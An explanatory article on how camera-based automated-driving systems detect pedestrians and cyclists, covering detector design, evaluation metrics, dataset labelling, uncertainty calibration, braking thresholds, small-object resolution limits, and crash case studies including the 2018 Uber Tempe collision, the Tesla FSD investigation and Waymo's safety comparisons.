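# Detecting pedestrians and cyclists under uncertainty in camera-based automated driving

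## What a camera-based detector reports about a person on the road

Pedestrian and cyclist detection is the part of automated driving that finds people on the road in sensor data. A camera-based system uses a detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box is an upright rectangle around a supposed object, with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers use the term "vulnerable road users" for people on the road who have no vehicle body to protect them. Most are on foot or on bicycles, but *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also includes wheelchair users, people on scooters and skateboards, and people with walkers or strollers.

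Everything in this output is an estimate. A box can be in the wrong place, have the wrong class or contain no object, and the detector can miss a real person entirely. Engineers therefore want each box to come with a measure of how much the rest of the system should rely on it.

### From the image to the planner

A camera behind the windscreen might capture a frame with a cyclist some way ahead. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, for example, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) recorded such frames in 31 European cities, at 1920 by 1024 pixels and 20 frames a second.

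The first and largest part of the network, its backbone, converts the pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers, coarser than the image, in which high values mark patterns that the network learned from labelled examples. Early layers detect edges, and later ones detect something like a leg or a wheel. A detection head then computes candidate boxes from these maps, each with four coordinates and a value for every class. Many detectors start from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes and shapes placed in a grid over the image, and the head shifts and stretches them to fit. The choice of templates matters for people because they are tall and narrow. The detectors that Braun and colleagues tested could neither learn from nor detect objects that matched no template.

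One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, go from features to boxes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. In both types, the head often ends in a softmax function, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest value for an object class becomes the confidence score.

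By this stage, the cyclist usually has many boxes. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating the process with the best remaining box. It cannot distinguish two boxes on one person from two boxes on two people, one half hidden behind the other. Braun and colleagues found both errors in Faster R-CNN, which left several boxes on some pedestrians in unusual poses and removed the only box on some people in groups. Detection transformers (DETR) avoid this step. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that training matches each object with one output, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. Zhang and colleagues list a real-time version, RT-DETR, among current detectors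 for road users, alongside recent YOLO models.

The system then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also more real people. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a correct detection rate of about 90% was acceptable for driver assistance, provided that false alarms were close to zero. A driver was still there to respond to anyone the system missed. Braun and colleagues expected self-driving vehicles to need much better performance.

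A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, usually with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be next and corrects the prediction with the new box, weighting each according to its presumed error. Tracking removes some mistakes because, as Mannion (2019) notes in *Vulnerable road user detection*, a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next. The planner then uses the tracked objects, usually with a forecast of their movement, to choose a speed and a path. In a modular system like this, the planner does not use the image itself, so it does not account for a person lost at any earlier step.

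### Correct, false and missed detections

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A detection of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the left shares 3,000 pixels with it, out of 5,000 that the two cover, for an IoU of 0.6. If the detection is 14 pixels too far to the left, the IoU falls to 0.48.

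For pedestrians, the overlap limit is usually 0.5, so the box with the 10-pixel error passes and the one with the 14-pixel error fails. A box above the limit is a correct detection, or true positive, but only one box can match each person. If several qualify, the one with the highest score counts and the others are false detections, or false positives. Boxes on posters, shop-window reflections and empty background are also false positives. A person is a missed detection, or false negative, if no box above the score threshold overlaps them enough. The 14-pixel error therefore counts as both a false detection and a miss, although that box might have worked quite well for a planner.

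Two ratios follow from the counts:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real people

If a detector returns 90 boxes for 100 pedestrians and 81 of the boxes are correct, its precision is 0.90 (81/90) and its recall is 0.81 (81/100). Both change with the score threshold. Average precision summarizes them across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve, which benchmarks approximate at a fixed set of recall levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

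Pedestrian researchers more often use the log-average miss rate. The miss rate is the share of real people that the detector misses, or one minus recall. Researchers read it off at nine thresholds, which they choose so that the number of false detections per image runs from 0.01 to 1 in equal logarithmic steps, and take the geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp[ (1/9) × Σ ln(miss rate at each of the nine points) ]

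A lower number is better. At 20 frames a second, the strictest of the nine points still allows a false box every five seconds on average, and the loosest allows 20 a second. These are rates before tracking, but they suggest that the number is only loosely related to performance at any setting a car could drive with.

A detector's reported score depends as much on which people are counted as on the formula. Most papers report results on a "reasonable" subset, which in the CityPersons dataset means people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show that this rule can leave out a pedestrian directly in front of the car. They instead defined a foreground group of clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. A 1.7-metre person appears that tall at 22 metres, which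 they estimate is the emergency braking distance from 30 km/h. The validation images contain 348 people in this group and 1,269 clearly visible people further away.

Feifel and colleagues then trained 44 detectors of four designs, all from the 2022 generation. On the reasonable subset, the best design had an average score of 9.1% and the weakest 11.6%. When the test covered only foreground pedestrians and counted a box as a false alarm only if it was unrelated to any person, the same two designs scored 1.6% and 1.9%, a difference within the run-to-run variation. The usual ranking had mostly reflected how well the detectors found distant people. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one foreground pedestrian even with the threshold as low as 0.01.

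### Who counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist

A detector can return only the classes in its training labels. The main driving datasets divide people into different classes, and they differ most in how they label a person on a bicycle.

| Dataset | Person on foot | Person on a bicycle | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Pedestrian, with a separate class for sitting people | One object: Cyclist | Karlsruhe, daytime, 2011 |
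| Cityscapes, with CityPersons boxes | Pedestrian | Rider, apart from pedestrians | 27 cities, nearly all German, dry daytime |
| BDD100K | Person | Separate labels: Rider and Bicycle | North America, half at night, varied weather |
| nuScenes | Adults, children, construction workers and police officers, merged for scoring | Bicycle, with an attribute for the rider | Boston and Singapore, including rain and night |

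*Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, sets out the KITTI classes, which put Segways under "Misc" with trailers. Cityscapes labels only the visible pixels of each object. CityPersons adds boxes to the Cityscapes images that cover each pedestrian's full extent, including hidden parts. In nuScenes, the rider is an attribute of the bicycle and can change while the object stays the same, according to the format description by Supervisely, a vendor of annotation software. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) shows that wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices are labelled but do not count toward the detection score, because the benchmark excludes classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

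These choices affect test results. A detector trained on KITTI draws one box around a bicycle and its rider. BDD100K labels them with two smaller boxes, so the detector's box might match neither. The rules that *WiderPerson* (2019) shares with CityPersons exclude riders from the pedestrian score. A box drawn on a rider doesn't count as a false alarm, and a detector could miss every cyclist in the test images without lowering its score.

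The matching rules differ too. The KITTI benchmark's rule page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires an overlap of 70% for cars but 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, so car scores are not directly comparable with pedestrian or cyclist scores on the same leaderboard. nuScenes uses three-dimensional boxes and matches them by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For PointPillars, an early lidar detector, average precision on pedestrians rose from 49.9% at the half-metre limit to 66.8% at four metres for the same detections. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that annotators labelled some objects that lidar or radar had picked up but no camera could see, which unfairly lowers the scores of camera-only methods. The same team made a separate dataset for ordinary image boxes, nuImages, with 93,000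 pictures.

Feng and colleagues give an idea of how large the combined effect can be. They trained a camera detector on BDD100K and tested it on KITTI and on a dataset from the company Lyft, using only cars and persons, the two classes defined the same way in all three. Mean average precision was 40.6% on BDD100K, 37.1% on KITTI and 5.3% on Lyft. The Lyft images were badly overexposed, and the team had to derive two-dimensional boxes from three-dimensional ones. Boxes derived this way tend to fit less tightly, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the detector and how much to the labels. A detector's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and an even poorer guide to its performance on the road.

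### Three questions behind one score

For any box, it may be uncertain whether an object is there, what it is, and exactly where it is. The confidence score combines the first two uncertainties. If a softmax head assigns 0.45 to "pedestrian", 0.45 to "rider" and 0.10 to "background", the combined probability that a person is present is 0.90. But the detector reports a score of 0.45, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 discards the box.

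An ordinary detector reports a person's position as four box coordinates, with no estimate of their error. Probabilistic detectors add that estimate. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the common form, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Average precision does not account for the variance. Feng and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same mean boxes and very different variances receive the same score.

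Researchers also sort uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as a dark figure in a night-time image, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A detector may be uncertain about a kind of vehicle or rider that was missing from its training images, and training on examples of it can help.

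Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Feng and colleagues warn that a network built to estimate one kind may pick up some of the other. In the more recent *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest versions of the YOLOv8 detector, while the aleatoric estimate depended mainly on the dataset. The two estimates were almost uncorrelated. This is consistent with the method separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but a low correlation shows only that the estimates differ, not that each measures the kind it is meant to.

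An uncertainty estimate, whatever its source, is useful only if it is calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the boxes that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8 are correct. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help distinguish people from posters. Feng and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning that the probability should concentrate on the right answer.

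With a reliable uncertainty estimate, a planner can slow down or leave more room when a low-confidence box may be a person or when a cyclist's position is uncertain, and can avoid braking hard for a probable reflection. The tracker can also use the estimate to give noisy boxes less weight, as *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) proposes for three-dimensional detectors.

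## Why errors on pedestrians and cyclists cost more than errors on cars

A planner should be more cautious about an uncertain detection when a mistake would do more harm. When two cars collide at town speeds, crumple zones, seat belts and airbags absorb much of the energy before it reaches the occupants, but a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a car takes the impact directly.

### Road deaths and impact speed

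In 2023, traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,314 pedestrians and injured about 68,000, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Roughly one in ten of these casualties died, compared with fewer than one in fifty casualties among all road users, most of whom were in vehicles. Both fractions are probably too high because many minor injuries are never reported to the police, but the gap between them is wide.

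Pedestrians made up 18% of the 40,901 people who died on US roads in 2023, and cyclists 3%. The European Commission counted about 20,400 road deaths in the European Union that year, 18% of them pedestrians and 10% cyclists. The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* estimates 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, 23% of them pedestrians and 6% cyclists.

A pedestrian's chance of surviving depends heavily on the car's speed at impact. Hussain and colleagues (2019) combined 20 studies of real crashes and estimated that the risk of death is 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h, 50% at 59 km/h and 90% at 80 km/h. Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by 11% on average, so an extra 10 km/h almost triples them. Risk also rises with age. A study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (Tefft, 2011) found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph (40 km/h)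 faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph (56 km/h).

Braking can save a life even when it comes too late to prevent the collision, because a slower impact is less likely to kill. The harm a detector's error causes therefore depends heavily on how fast the car is going and how far away the person is.

### How far away the car must detect a person

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and some more while they slow it down:

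stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds from camera to brakes and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 9 m | 1.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19 m | 2.2 s |
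| 70 km/h | 9.7 m | 23.6 m | 33 m | 2.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 48.2 m | 62 m | 4.0 s |

The car must already have detected the person at these distances, which are optimistic. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h rises from 19 metres to 26. Feifel and colleagues used 22 metres for 30 km/h, which implies a longer delay, gentler braking or both. At 62 metres, detection is also harder because a person fills only a small patch of the image.

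Small delays matter because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds too late, which is four frames at 20 frames a second. It travels 2.8 metres further before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h instead of stopping just short. If the car detects the pedestrian from 15 metres away, the impact speed is 29 km/h. From 10 metres, it is 43 km/h, well into the range where the risk of death climbs steeply.

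The person is usually moving as well. In the 2.2 seconds that the car needs to stop from 50 km/h, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 11 metres. The car may therefore have to predict the person's path and start braking while they are still on the pavement or in a side street. Slowing down without stopping is sometimes enough, because it gives the person more time to get out of the way.

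### The probability at which braking pays

The planner has to weigh an uncertain detection against the cost of stopping for nothing. Let p be the probability that there is a person in the car's path, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real person, and C_false the cost of braking hard when nobody is there. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

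p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a pedestrian or cyclist is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the threshold for braking is a probability of 0.01. For a slow bump into another car's rear, the ratio might be 9, which gives a threshold of 0.10. These ratios are only illustrations. For a fatal collision, 99 is probably far too low, since the US government values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses.

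The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm from the collision. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss). When e is one half and C_miss is 99 times C_false, the threshold is about 0.02. A car should therefore brake on quite weak evidence of a person ahead, even if it is too late to stop in time.

A planner with a braking threshold of 0.01 needs low scores to be reliable. Many systems discard boxes with scores well above 0.01, so the planner never receives them. When it does receive low scores, errors in them can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose needless braking has a cost of 1 and ignoring a person has a cost of 99, which puts the threshold at 0.01. The planner then ignores boxes with a score of 0.009. If 5% of those boxes are in fact people, ignoring one has an expected cost of 4.95, compared with 0.95 for braking. If instead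 only 0.1% of the boxes scored just above the threshold are people, the planner brakes at an expected cost of about 1 to avoid an expected cost of about 0.1.

Checking such scores takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, a calibrated detector would have about 100 real people, and chance alone would often shift that count by ten up or down. To check this separately for cyclists at night, an engineer needs 10,000 such boxes from the areas around them in those conditions. Low thresholds also don't help when the detector draws no box around a person, and Feifel and colleagues found such misses even among nearby pedestrians.

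Needless braking causes crashes too. A driver close behind may not react in time, and passengers can fall or hit the seat in front. C_false should include these harms. If a vehicle is following so closely that C_false rises tenfold, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The right threshold therefore varies with the traffic behind the car, and a system without a good view to the rear has to guess it. The threshold stays low because seat belts and the vehicle body still protect people in the following car.

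The frequency of false alarms is a harder problem. At the rates that pedestrian benchmarks allow, passengers would not accept a car that braked hard for every false box. The planner can wait another frame or two to see whether the box persists, though the car travels 0.7 metres per frame at 50 km/h. It can also begin with a mild response. If easing off carries a twentieth of the penalty of hard braking and removes a quarter of the harm, its threshold is 0.002, so the car can slow slightly for a faint detection and brake hard only if the evidence grows.

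### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber handled false alarms differently in the test cars it ran in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The system used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

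| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
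| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her first, when the car was more than 100 metres away. At about 72 km/h, the car needed some 35 metres to stop under the assumptions used above. It was still nearly 50 metres away when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle, so the failure came after the sensors had detected her in time.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object with no known movement, and so as stationary. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned her the usual goal of that class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. She had moved steadily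 toward the car's lane under every label, but the software discarded that evidence of where she was going because it was uncertain what she was.

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company told investigators that without the delay, false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

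Two other limits made the delay worse. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², although the Tempe police calculated that the SUV could have managed about 9 m/s² on that road. It could also increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left. And if full braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed not to use it to make the collision less severe. After the one-second delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Hussain and colleagues estimate that more than half of pedestrians hit at that speed die. The car had been about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. Braking at 8 m/s² after half a second would have cut the impact speed to roughly 47 km/h.

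Every classification in the timeline came from radar or lidar. The pedestrian becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, when she is less than 40 metres away. A system that relied on that camera alone would have had barely enough distance to avoid hitting her.

The Volvo also had a factory emergency braking system that used radar and a camera. Uber had switched it off because it and Uber's own driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to pass, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might well have been worse.

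The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It also criticised Uber for an inadequate safety culture. The operator was the main safeguard when the software held back braking, but she had spent about a third of the drive looking down.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. It is unclear from the records how many of these followed a needless stop. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more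 than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation using the crash data, newer software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which is consistent with the crash timeline. Much of the apparent trade-off between missed people and false alarms had come from poor tracking.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects the road and everything on it using only cameras, without lidar or radar. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. A human driver has to supervise FSD. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) noted that one of the crashes had killed a pedestrian.

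On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit a 71-year-old woman at high speed on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, killing her. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that she had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in blinding sun. Her family sued Tesla and settled in June 2026. Neither side disclosed the terms.

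The alleged defect is in the FSD software that is supposed to detect when the camera images have deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Such a late alert is of little use, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 100 km/h travels 42 metres before touching the brake. In several further crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

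Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than it knows of, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels made them hard to identify. The agency has not published the detector's output from the moments before the pedestrian's death, so it is unclear whether the network missed her or detected her too late.

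On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. This analysis, which is required before the agency can seek a recall, now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One request is for everything connected with an internal document whose title, as given by the Chinese site 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), translates as "radar saves us". When that article appeared in late July, the investigation was still open and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

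### Robotaxis and human drivers

Individual crashes show how a system can fail, but not how often. The largest published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of its crashes that injured anyone with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

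| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, ignore the uncertainty in the human figures. Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the police figures to match. Without that correction, the reductions would be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. None of the cities has much snow. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

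These are a company's figures about its own cars, but independent research also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers, and a rate for crashes of all kinds 68% below. The rate for all crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. All of this is weak evidence about camera-only systems, but it does establish that an automated car can hit far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than people do.

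Waymo's figures also help answer the objection about needless braking. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, against about a sixth for human drivers. Part of the difference arises because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, types of crash whose rates fall by less than the total rate make up a larger share of the crashes that remain. Waymo's car may have been the one behind in some of the 88 rear-end collisions, and the totals do not separate out those that followed an unnecessary stop. But even if needless braking caused all 88, that is still 81 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

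## How few pixels a distant person fills, and the effect on boxes and distance estimates

A person's size in an image shrinks in proportion to their distance from the camera. Engineers describe this with the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point that all the light passes through:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

The same relation holds for width. The focal length in pixels depends on both the lens and the sensor. A camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of 960 pixels if it covers a 90° field of view, and about 3,580 pixels if it covers only 30°. The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and gives each size as height by width, in pixels.

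| Distance | Adult (1.7 × 0.5 m) | Child (1.2 × 0.35 m) | Rear of a car (1.5 × 1.8 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 × 50 | 120 × 35 | 150 × 180 |
| 20 m | 85 × 25 | 60 × 18 | 75 × 90 |
| 50 m | 34 × 10 | 24 × 7 | 30 × 36 |
| 100 m | 17 × 5 | 12 × 4 | 15 × 18 |

At 50 metres, the adult fills about 340 pixels and the car more than 1,000. They are about equally tall, but the car is wider. A cyclist seen from behind is not much wider than a pedestrian, but one crossing the road is about as wide as the car. Stopping from 100 km/h takes about 62 metres, and at that distance the adult is 27 pixels tall and 8 wide.

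Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026, *Descriptor*) recorded 4,000 pairs of thermal and colour images from the roof of a car around Grenoble, and calculated how tall a person 50 metres away would appear. On one of their two thermal sensors, a 1.75-metre adult would be 28.8 pixels tall and a one-metre child 16.5. The other sensor has smaller pixels, which raises the figures to 40.8 and 23.3. Their colour camera spreads 1,448 pixels over 45°, so the same adult would be about 61 pixels tall. More than 35% of the unobstructed people in the thermal test images are 29 pixels tall or less.

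A minimum height in pixels therefore corresponds to a different distance for each camera. Feifel and colleagues take an adult at 22 metres to be 190 pixels tall, which implies a focal length of about 2,460 pixels. With such a camera, the 50-pixel minimum of the "reasonable" subset corresponds to 84 metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels it corresponds to 34 metres, and an engineer could infer little from a good score on that subset about how well the system detects people further away.

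### What the network keeps of a small person

The backbone shrinks the image in steps, and a typical detector computes its boxes from feature maps at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the input resolution. The adult at 50 metres covers about 4 by 1 cells of the finest map. In the coarsest, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the person fills less than a third of one cell, with the rest taken up by background such as road, hedge or a parked car.

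The network can still represent the person, because each cell holds a few hundred numbers, enough in principle to record a narrow upright shape and its position in the patch. But it learns to do so only if the training data contain enough people who appear this small. In a check of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that two common detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, rarely predicted small boxes, and attributed this to the lack of small objects in their training data.

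Much of the loss can happen before the network's first layer, because many detectors shrink the image to a default width of 640 pixels to save time. For an image 1,920 pixels wide, that leaves the adult at 50 metres about 11 pixels tall and 3 wide. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested several detectors on video of pedestrians from elevated cameras. At 640 pixels, no model made more than five detections in four frames of a scene. At 1,280 pixels, a mid-sized YOLOv8 model did much better but still missed most pedestrians, finding 43% in one scene and 26% in another.

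The usual alternative is to cut the image into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each at full resolution. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) compared the options on drone footage of a walking person, checking whether the person was among the detector's 16 highest-ranked candidates. From a height of 117.5 metres, the person was among them in 1.8% of samples with the whole image at 640 pixels, 89.0% at 1,280 pixels and 91.7% with tiles. The 1,280-pixel version required 4 times as much computation as the 640-pixel version, and the tiles required 24 times as much.

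From 9.3 metres the order reversed, with 69.2% at 640 pixels, 17.3% at 1,280 and 3.8% with tiles. The detector was trained on aerial images with tiny people, so its training data probably had few examples of a person filling much of a tile. All the samples show the same walker, dressed in red on bright gravel, so the high figures are close to a best case. The reversal matters for cars because a driving camera often captures one person at 5 metres and another at 80 in the same frame.

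Detectors handle this range with multi-scale features, using a fine feature map to find small objects and a coarse one to find large objects. The fine maps come from early layers and contain little information about whole objects, so many designs enlarge the coarse maps and add them to the fine ones. Braun and colleagues compared some of these remedies in 2018. On people 30 to 60 pixels tall, a Faster R-CNN with a single feature map had a log-average miss rate of 23.4%. Enlarging every image by a factor of 1.3 reduced this to 17.1%, but the version without enlargement ran 66% faster. YOLOv3, which predicts from three maps, reached 17.8% without enlargement, although its backbone was also different. Enlarging an image gives the network more cells and template boxes for the same pixels, but adds no information about the person.

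Tiling can require less computation in a car than on a drone. With a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of anyone more than 50 metres away appear less than 28 pixels below the horizon, and the head of a 1.7-metre adult appears less than 6 pixels above it. A detector could therefore examine one narrow strip at full resolution and the rest of the image at a lower resolution. In practice, the strip must be wider to allow for hills and the car's pitching.

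### Why small boxes fail the overlap test

Suppose a detector draws a box of exactly the right size, but d pixels too far to one side. Two boxes of width w then share a width of w − d and together cover w + d. Their height cancels out, so

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

A 4-pixel sideways shift reduces the intersection over union to 6/14, or 0.43, for the pedestrian at 50 metres and to 32/40, or 0.80, for the car. The pedestrian's box fails at a threshold of 0.5, while the car's passes even at KITTI's threshold of 0.7. To pass at 0.5, a box can shift by at most a third of its width, which is 3.3 pixels for this pedestrian. The car's box can shift by 6.4 pixels and still pass at 0.7.

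Labeling errors use up some of this allowance. Braun and colleagues asked their annotators to place each side of a box to within two pixels. If the annotator's box is two pixels too far left and the detector's is two pixels too far right, the boxes are offset by four pixels and do not match, although each error is within the annotators' tolerance.

*Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) shifted random boxes diagonally and found that small boxes lost much more overlap than large ones for the same number of pixels. The first few pixels of a shift reduced overlap the most. Size errors have a similar effect. According to *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023), if one box is r times as tall and r times as wide as the other, their IoU can be no higher than 1/r². A perfectly centred box therefore fails a 0.5 IoU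 threshold if it is 1.42 times too tall and too wide, which for the distant pedestrian means about 48 by 14 pixels instead of 34 by 10. The paper also proposes a modified overlap score that falls more slowly for small boxes.

Reported results depend heavily on the IoU threshold. *MQCODet* (2026), a detector for small pedestrians in paired colour and thermal images from drones, has a mean average precision of 79.4% at a threshold of 0.5 and 29.5% at 0.75, for the same detections.

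A roadside lidar study, *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026), shows how errors in box position can look like a failure to detect people. Its detector found 86% of pedestrians when a match required an overlap of at least 0.25, but the median overlap of the matched boxes was 0.461, so most of them counted as errors when the threshold was 0.5. Correcting only the horizontal position of the boxes raised average precision by 44 percentage points, while correcting only their size raised it by 11 and correcting only their height above the ground made no difference. The detector used a grid in which a pedestrian was 2.4 cells wide and a car 6.4, so the same position error reduced overlap about 2.6 times as much for a pedestrian as for a car.

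The study fixed much of this by moving each pedestrian's box to the centre of the lidar points inside it. A camera-only system has no lidar points, so it can't make this correction. The problem also affects its confidence scores, because engineers checking their calibration count any box that fails the overlap test as wrong.

### Whether overlap measures danger

A box that sits 4 pixels too far to one side of a person at 50 metres fails the overlap test, although the error is only 20 centimetres on the road and hardly matters to a planner that leaves a metre of room. A box that ends 4 pixels above the same person's feet passes with an IoU of 0.88, but this error can be far more dangerous, because a system that calculates distance from the height of the box would place the person at 57 metres instead of 50.

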